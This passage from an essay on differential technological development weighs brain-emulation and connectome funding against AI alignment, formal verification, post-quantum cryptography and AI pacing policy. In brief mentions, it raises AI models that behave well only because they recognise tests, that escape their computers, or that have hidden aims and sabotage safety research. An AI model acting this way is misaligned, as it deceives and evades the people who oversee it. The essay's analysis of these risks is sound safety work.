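Neither success reversed the order in which technologies arrived. The human genome sequence had no dangerous rival. Solar power arrived more than half a century after the first coal-fired power stations, and much of the damage it was meant to prevent had been done by the time it became cheap. These two cases show that funders can speed up a technology whose core already works and help it replace an older one, but making it arrive first is harder.

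### Was it just bad management?

A simpler explanation for the failures is that the wrong people were in charge. The Human Brain Project strongly supports this explanation. Its first leaders provoked the revolt of 2014, and some researchers blamed its scattered results on a lack of focus. On this view, a well-run project could have steered the technology.

If management was the problem, replacing the managers should have helped. The Human Brain Project replaced them in 2015 and made several more leadership changes between 2016 and 2020. It then became much better at meeting its targets, so management clearly mattered. But its results were still fragmented. In 2023, after the project had worked for three years to join its parts together, Viktor Jirsa told Scientific American that the robotics research still had "zero link to the more clinically driven group". By then the project had also given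 up its original goal, so the new managers' success was in pursuing a different one.

The other programs are a better test of whether bad management caused the failures, because they were organized so differently. Blue Brain had a single director for most of its life, steady funding and no rebellious partners, and it did not produce a simulated human brain either. IBM ran its part of SyNAPSE well enough to deliver four times as many cores as it had promised. MICrONS coordinated three institutions and produced its map. SyNAPSE and MICrONS both achieved the aims that engineers knew how to meet and missed those that depended on an unknown principle of learning. Bad management is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would probably have hurt both kinds of work.

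The successful efforts did not need harmony either. James Watson, the first head of the American genome effort, resigned in 1992 after a dispute with the director of NIH over whether to patent genes, and the public project later had a bitter rivalry with Celera. No one managed the development of solar power as a whole. Companies in several countries competed and many went bankrupt, but modules kept getting cheaper.

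There are only a few cases, and the change of leadership in 2015 was not a clean experiment because the new board inherited the old partners and contracts. Better managers from the start would probably have delivered more for €607 million and, more importantly, might have chosen a better goal, as Bargmann and Newsome's group did for the BRAIN Initiative. But that group chose well by asking for tools that scientists already had some idea how to build and leaving a simulated brain out of its goals. A funder who wanted emulation to come before AI could not have made that choice without giving up that aim.

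## What the record implies for differential development in AI safety

With AI advancing quickly, people who want emulation to come before human-level AI may have only a few years left. Some have kept that aim anyway, while others have narrowed it to mapping the parts of the brain they think could help make AI safe.

### The case for funding emulation or connectomes now

*Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the original aim. Its author expects emulated people to be much cheaper to consult than biological ones, so AI developers could ask for human judgment far more often. AI would have less of an advantage over people who can think fast and copy themselves, and companies would have less reason to build it if emulations could already do much of the work. People would also have learned to secure their computers against emulated criminals and spies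 before they had to deal with hostile AI.

The author concedes that the neuroscience needed for emulation might improve AI, and that emulations could speed up the whole economy, including AI research. A commenter objected that sadists could run many copies of a mind in extreme suffering.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that emulation can arrive first but still wants better maps of the brain's wiring. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) argues that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem mostly do other things, including producing the innate drives that determine what the rest of the brain finds rewarding. Engineers who copied only the learning algorithms might build a very capable AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. Byrnes therefore hopes that researchers will understand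 the drives first and the cortex as late as possible.

Byrnes thinks connectomes favor that order. A map of more cortex mainly shows what one animal has learned and little about how it learned. The circuits behind the drives are small and all different, so each needs its own map. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he estimates that there are a few thousand relevant neuron groups and says that researchers carefully characterize about ten a year. At that rate, the work would take centuries.

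MICrONS supports half of this argument, since its map of mouse cortex contributed nothing to machine learning. The other half is untested. Even with a complete map, researchers would still have to find the circuits that produce compassion and then build something similar into an AI. This would be most useful if future AI learned in a brain-like way. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, which looks less likely after three more years of rapid progress.

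In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose that Congress spend $150 million over five years on complete connectomes of five small mammals with contrasting social lives: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and naked mole-rats live in cooperative colonies, so differences in their wiring might show how brains produce social behavior. The team would deliver the first mouse connectome after two years and finish all the data in the fifth. Both authors have a stake in the proposal. Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the mapping method, and Marblestone co-founded the organization behind it.

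Their plan avoids several mistakes of the Human Brain Project by having one full-time team and a target that anyone can check. But they also promise wiring templates for neuromorphic chips and a workshop on "brain-inspired neuromorphic spin-offs". Congress is more likely to fund a program with many benefits, so even people who want connectomes for safety have a reason to advertise the spillover that opponents fear.

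### Would partial progress mainly help AI?

Opponents of emulation research expect AI companies to benefit from it first. They think the common shortcut of training a neural network to fill in for missing measurements would make matters worse. Eon did this for the controllers that moved its fly's legs. The result may work well, but each part that comes from training instead of the brain weakens the reason to expect human values, so a project could produce a capable system that is only partly human.

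Byrnes and the opposing author disagree less about connectomes than the titles of their posts suggest. In their exchange, Byrnes agrees that a project with the general goal of human emulation would probably do harm, and the other author says the opposing argument was not mainly about projects that only map wiring. They differ over how much acceleration of AI to accept. Byrnes would accept a small chance of it for a project that is likely to teach researchers something important about alignment. The other author wants to delay AI for as long as possible and doubts that anyone can predict such trade-offs well enough to fund projects on that basis.

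Byrnes also doubts that anyone can emulate a brain without understanding it, so he does not worry much about people stealing a half-finished copy. He points out that even the fastest computer cannot run *Pong*, a video game from 1972, in real time by simulating every transistor. Engineers run old games by reproducing the logic and ignoring the transistors. If brains are similar, whoever can emulate one will already know enough to build brain-like AI.

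### What would $100 million buy?

A memo posted on LessWrong in April 2026 gives numerical estimates for both sides of the argument. Its author developed the estimates with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which wrote most of the appendices.

The harm would come from bringing AI forward. The author assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on relevant neuroscience. An extra $100 million for emulation would therefore bring AI forward by

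0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The 7% depends on which neuroscience counts as relevant. At different points, the memo puts annual spending on overlapping kinds of basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion, $1–2 billion and $2–4 billion. At the lowest total, $100 million is 20% of a year's spending, and AI arrives about two days sooner. If neuroscience also contributes 10% of AI progress, the memo's high estimate, AI arrives about a week sooner.

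Those percentages are based on treating emulation research as ordinary neuroscience, which has given AI researchers only occasional rough hints. Opponents worry more about a project that nearly succeeds. There is no track record for such a project, but $100 million is unlikely to get anyone that close.

The memo's author sees little use for emulations in an open race with AI. Even with help from human-level AI, the first one would take about a year, because researchers would still have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on a mouse and scan a human brain. It would then need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mostly to hold its synapses in memory. The central estimate for running it is $40,000 an hour, and it would think at most five times as fast as a person. An hour of human-speed thinking would therefore cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.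 Emulated people would probably not be cheap to consult for the first few decades of the technology, unless computing costs fall very fast.

The author therefore considers a special case in which governments halt further AI development once human-level AI exists and use the time to build emulations. Suppose the halt, or moratorium, has the same chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months, and earlier research saves Δ months. The saved time matters only if the moratorium collapses between the earlier finishing date and the later one. The chance of that is

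e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT) ≈ Δ · h · e^(−hT)

Saving time makes little difference if h is tiny, because the emulations arrive in time anyway, or if h is large, because the moratorium collapses long before they are ready. The chance that the saved time matters is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo assumes that T is 12 months and that $100 million saves 0.3 months, or about nine days, so the spending could add at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9% to the chance that the emulations arrive in time.

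The author reduces this to 0.3%, since a moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the most favorable chance of collapsing. The remaining inputs are a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance that world politics would then permit a moratorium, and a cut of ten percentage points in the risk of existential catastrophe if emulations arrived in time:

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

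The last three factors are guesses, and tripling any one of them triples the answer. The nine-day figure is easier to challenge. According to the memo, working out the rules of plasticity will be the bottleneck, and earlier research can't help much because the task needs AI close to human level. But the memo also says that each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature, however clever the AI is. A funder could collect measurements from such neurons in advance. If this saved three months, the benefit would be about ten times as large. However, nobody has learned the full plasticity rules of even one type of neuron, so a funder could easily collect the wrong measurements.

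The bigger problem is that the harm seems to exceed the benefit on the memo's own figures. Suppose an extra year to prepare for AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then raise the risk by about 21 in a million, which is seven times the benefit, and losing two days would raise it by about twenty times the benefit. To break even at 0.8 days, the investment would have to save about two months instead of nine days. This suggests that a general push for human emulation is a poor use of money meant for AI safety. It doesn't settle the argument over mapping the hypothalamus, which might help with alignment without leading to an emulation.

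### Better candidates than emulation

Emulation fails most of Sandberg's four conditions for differential development. Three kinds of research that people already fund as protection against AI or other new technologies do better.

| Condition | AI alignment research | Formal software verification | Post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly on the hazard | Yes, if it changes a model's aims as well as its behavior | Only for flaws in software | Yes, for codebreaking by quantum computers |
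| People can judge its effects | Partly | Yes, for the property proved | Mostly, after years of attempted attacks |
| Has an existing core | Yes for today's models, uncertain for much stronger ones | Yes | Yes |
| Funding can influence it | Yes, but companies already pay for the useful parts | Yes | Yes, especially through standards |

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It addresses the main danger most directly, but its results are the hardest to judge. A model that behaves well in every test may have good aims, or it may only be behaving well because it recognized the tests. Researchers try to tell the difference, for example by examining a model's internal activity, but they have no standard as clear as the Human Genome Project's limit on the rate of sequencing errors.

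Formal verification has such a standard. Engineers specify a property that a program should have, such as never reading memory outside its limits, and prove mathematically that the program has it. A simple program called a proof checker confirms every step. The method used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem.

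Such proofs could make it harder for hackers to steal an AI model, or for an AI to break out of the computer it runs on, but they don't change the model's goals. A proof covers only the property someone specified, and some of these proofs apply only to inputs up to a set size. Claude found and patched bugs in some of the libraries before it could prove them secure. The ability to find bugs helps defenders, but attackers can also use it on unverified software.

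### Post-quantum cryptography, a defense that came early

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them quickly. Nobody is publicly known to have built one large enough, but replacements for the vulnerable methods are already available. NIST, the US standards agency, opened a public competition for them in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

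This is the kind of sequence Bostrom recommended in 2002, with the defense ready before the weapon. It was possible partly because cryptographers had thirty years of warning and a precise description of the attack. Quantum computers were also hard to build, so the defenders did not have to speed up much to finish first. And the competition gave experts a reason to attack each other's designs. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a version of SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on a single processor core. This was a useful result, but it would have been a disaster if companies had already adopted SIKE.

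Publishing a standard early is still not enough. Organizations take years to replace their encryption, and spies can record messages now to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple rule. A message is safe only if

s + m < q

where s is how many years it must stay secret, m is how many years the switch will take, and q is how many years remain before someone has a suitable quantum computer. If a hospital must protect its records for 15 years and needs five years to switch, a quantum computer 18 years away is already too close.

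On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal Claude model had found. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum attack on certain problems about lattices with extra structure. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, when n is 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, which is enormous but far smaller than 2¹⁰²⁴.

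The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. It expects the attack to improve but advised organizations to continue switching. On December 3, NIST said it remained confident in its standards. That week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

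The lattice results make the protection somewhat less certain, but they also show the value of having it early, because cryptographers can look for improved attacks while there is still time to change the standards. NIST had also prepared for lattices to fail. Its third standard, for signatures, relies on hash functions instead, and in 2025 it chose a backup for ML-KEM that uses error-correcting codes. A funder of AI safety could likewise support methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

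Alignment researchers can only partly predict the abilities and weaknesses of the AI systems they are preparing for, whereas cryptographers preparing for quantum computers knew they had to resist a specific attack, Shor's algorithm.

### When safety research makes AI more useful

Cryptographers could work on ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant encryption standard, without helping anyone build a quantum computer. Alignment research is much more likely to advance the technology it is meant to make safe, because alignment researchers work on the same models that AI companies sell.

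The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced for deep learning in 2017. People compare two outputs, A and B, and choose the better one. Researchers then train a second network to assign each output a reward r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Researchers train the original model to produce outputs with high rewards. Christiano and colleagues wanted to teach goals that people can recognize but not write down, a problem close to the original worry about programming values.

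The method also made language models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the ordinary 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained in a similar way, and its success drew a lot of investment into AI.

Some safety researchers therefore think the work did more harm than good. Marblestone and Payne call the method a workaround that seems to leave a model's hidden goals unchanged, and if that is right, companies got a better product while the harder problem remained. Christiano argued in 2023 that the acceleration was modest, because companies had strong reasons to make their models useful and would soon have found a way. He also thought researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could study how they fail.

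Christiano is probably right that someone would have developed the method soon, because obvious demand attracts several teams. But this weakens the case for spending safety money on the research, since companies would also have produced its safety benefits. Even a year's delay might also have mattered if it had postponed the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT.

Byrnes suggests a test that would have helped, which is to ask whether AI developers need a result to build powerful AI. Researchers sometimes skip this question and justify publishing a result because alignment requires it. If developers need it too, someone will discover it before powerful AI arrives anyway, and publishing early only brings that arrival closer. Byrnes prefers problems that developers can ignore, so he works on what an AI should find rewarding, while most of the field studies how to make an AI pursue whatever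 reward it has. Developers can build a powerful system without solving his problem, so it may stay unsolved unless someone works on it for its own sake.

The opposing author replies that such work may be safe only because it avoids the hard part. To make an advanced AI's values stable, researchers may have to understand how its intelligence works, and that understanding would also help people build it. The author also thinks funders are bad at telling the two kinds of research apart, and compares them to used-car buyers who should leave the lot because they can't recognize the good deals.

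Stopping alignment funding for that reason seems too strong a response, because companies will keep improving AI either way. The same concern is a good reason for funders to ask for evidence. They could require applicants to explain who would want the result even without caring about safety, and to keep some results private when every AI company would want them.

### Getting markets to pay for protection

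Conversely, companies may neglect protection that doesn't sell. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, proposes widening the alignment problem from AI systems to the societies that build them. A society would have to get its institutions, above all its markets, to prioritize technologies that reduce risk, while keeping its liberal values. Aligning one company's AI would not be enough, because a rival or an army could build another without the same care.

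Aviation shows that commercial incentives can promote safety, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. AI products also put people who aren't customers at risk, and companies have less reason to spend money protecting them. Liability laws, insurance and government purchasing could give companies more reason to do so without requiring officials to choose a particular research method.

Funders would still have to decide which technologies count as protective. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help people keep up with AI, and others call them obviously dangerous, because a company or government could use them to control people. A missile shield could protect a country from attack or make its leaders more willing to attack first. Nielsen finds it much easier to classify existing technologies, such as fire-resistant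 building materials, than to predict the long-run effects of new ones. That favors improving protections that already work over pursuing distant inventions like emulation.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related proposal in 2023 under the name "d/acc". The "d" stands mainly for defensive, but also for decentralized and democratic. He wants people to accelerate technologies that make attacks harder without giving one authority control over everyone, such as secure software, clean indoor air and vaccines that are quick to make. These are useful even if the danger comes from somewhere unexpected; for example, a vaccine works whether a person or an AI designed the virus.

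Defense of this kind would probably not stop an AI far more capable than its opponents, because it might find a weakness nobody had thought to defend. Buterin has partly accepted this limit. In January 2025 he suggested that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare.

### Speeding up protection or slowing AI

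Suppose a protection needs P years of work at today's pace and dangerous AI needs A years. If funders make protection research go r times as fast, and AI goes s times as fast as now, protection arrives first when

P/r < A/s, or r/s > P/A

If P is six years and A is three, r/s must be more than 2. Funders could more than double the pace of protection, governments could cut the pace of AI to less than half, or they could do some of both. Doubling the pace of protection is hard when the work depends on trained people or slow experiments, so slowing AI may sometimes be easier. The two speeds also affect each other. Safety research that improves AI raises s, and slowing AI may lower r if researchers need stronger models to study.

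Bostrom originally thought a ban on a commercially valuable technology would probably fail. Nielsen considers this too dismissive. House locks are worth having even though they don't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they are more likely to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority makes and enforces the decision. Few armies badly wanted blinding laser weapons, and governments largely agreed to ban them in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because many people needed it and code is easy to copy.

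Frontier AI has features of both cases. Training the strongest models takes huge data centers that are hard to hide, and the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nielsen thinks it might take a rival well over a decade to match its machines. But companies and governments strongly want AI, no single authority controls them, and a finished model is a file that can be copied. Sandberg also found that bans affect open research and legitimate businesses more than criminals. For now, that would help a ban on frontier AI work, because legitimate businesses build the strongest models.

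On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was partly a request for differential development, since nobody can enforce a limit on AI development without reliable ways to check that others are keeping to it.

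In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier AI companies in a second essay on pacing. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger model would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

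*"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* (MichaelA, 2021) distinguishes three reasons to slow a technology: to let something else come first, to make change more gradual, or simply to have it happen later. Amodei's wait would mostly make change more gradual. If four generations of models separate today's systems from dangerous ones, the waits would add 240 to 360 days. That is a long time for testing a model or patching software but too short for developing a new field of science, so the waits would change the arrival order only for protections that are already nearly ready.

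David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The risk is real because a company with hundreds of safety staff can comply more easily than a new competitor can. But a rule that delays the leading company's next model would hurt that company more than most. Trump said in early November that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the United States far behind China. Fear of falling behind is the usual argument against any limit that only one country adopts.

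Deciding what to measure is also hard. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later that companies could easily game this measure and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which improves a model in ways the measure misses.

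Byrnes sees a similar danger in public campaigns against today's AI. Researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful could present themselves as the safe alternative and gain support from people who want a pause. His opponent in the debate is more hopeful that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could together delay AI considerably, though not forever.

A slowdown has one clear advantage over funding a particular protection, because nobody has to know in advance which protection will work. The brain programs show how often planners get such predictions wrong. But a slowdown uses up political support every month it lasts, and the extra time has little value if nobody has funded the research it is meant to allow.

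### Where the comparison with brain projects breaks down

The failures of the brain programs are not a reason to expect AI safety research to fail in the same way. Brain-simulation projects tried to copy something they could barely measure. Safety researchers can run the system they study as many times as they like, record every number inside it and change any part. An experiment on a small model may take a day, whereas the main MICrONS results took seven years.

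Safety research can also draw on more people than emulation can. Someone who trains language models can start studying how the models deceive people without learning many new methods, and funding can bring about small changes in direction like this. They can just as easily go back to improving AI, where salaries are higher.

The biggest difference is that AI can now do some of the work. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries and its results on lattices are protective research that would have taken specialists much longer. AI also helps with proofreading in brain mapping, but a microscope still has to image the tissue. Much of AI safety consists of code, mathematics and experiments on computers, so fewer physical steps like this slow it down.

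AI also speeds up AI research, so that advantage does not automatically put protection first. If AI makes both protective work and AI research three times as fast, r and s are both 3, and r/s is still 1. Protection gains only if someone gives it a larger share of the AI labor and computing power, or if the protective task is unusually well suited to AI. AI companies decide most of this allocation, since they have the strongest models months before anyone else. An outside funder may therefore achieve more by paying for computing time and early access to those models than by starting another research institute.

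Using AI for safety research also creates a problem that the brain projects never had, because researchers may not be able to trust the AI. A model with hidden aims could do poor work on the methods meant to reveal them. Formal proofs partly solve this, since a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, but people still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one they needed. Nobody has a similar checker yet for research on a model's aims, so people have to judge that work themselves or rely on other models that they may not fully trust either.
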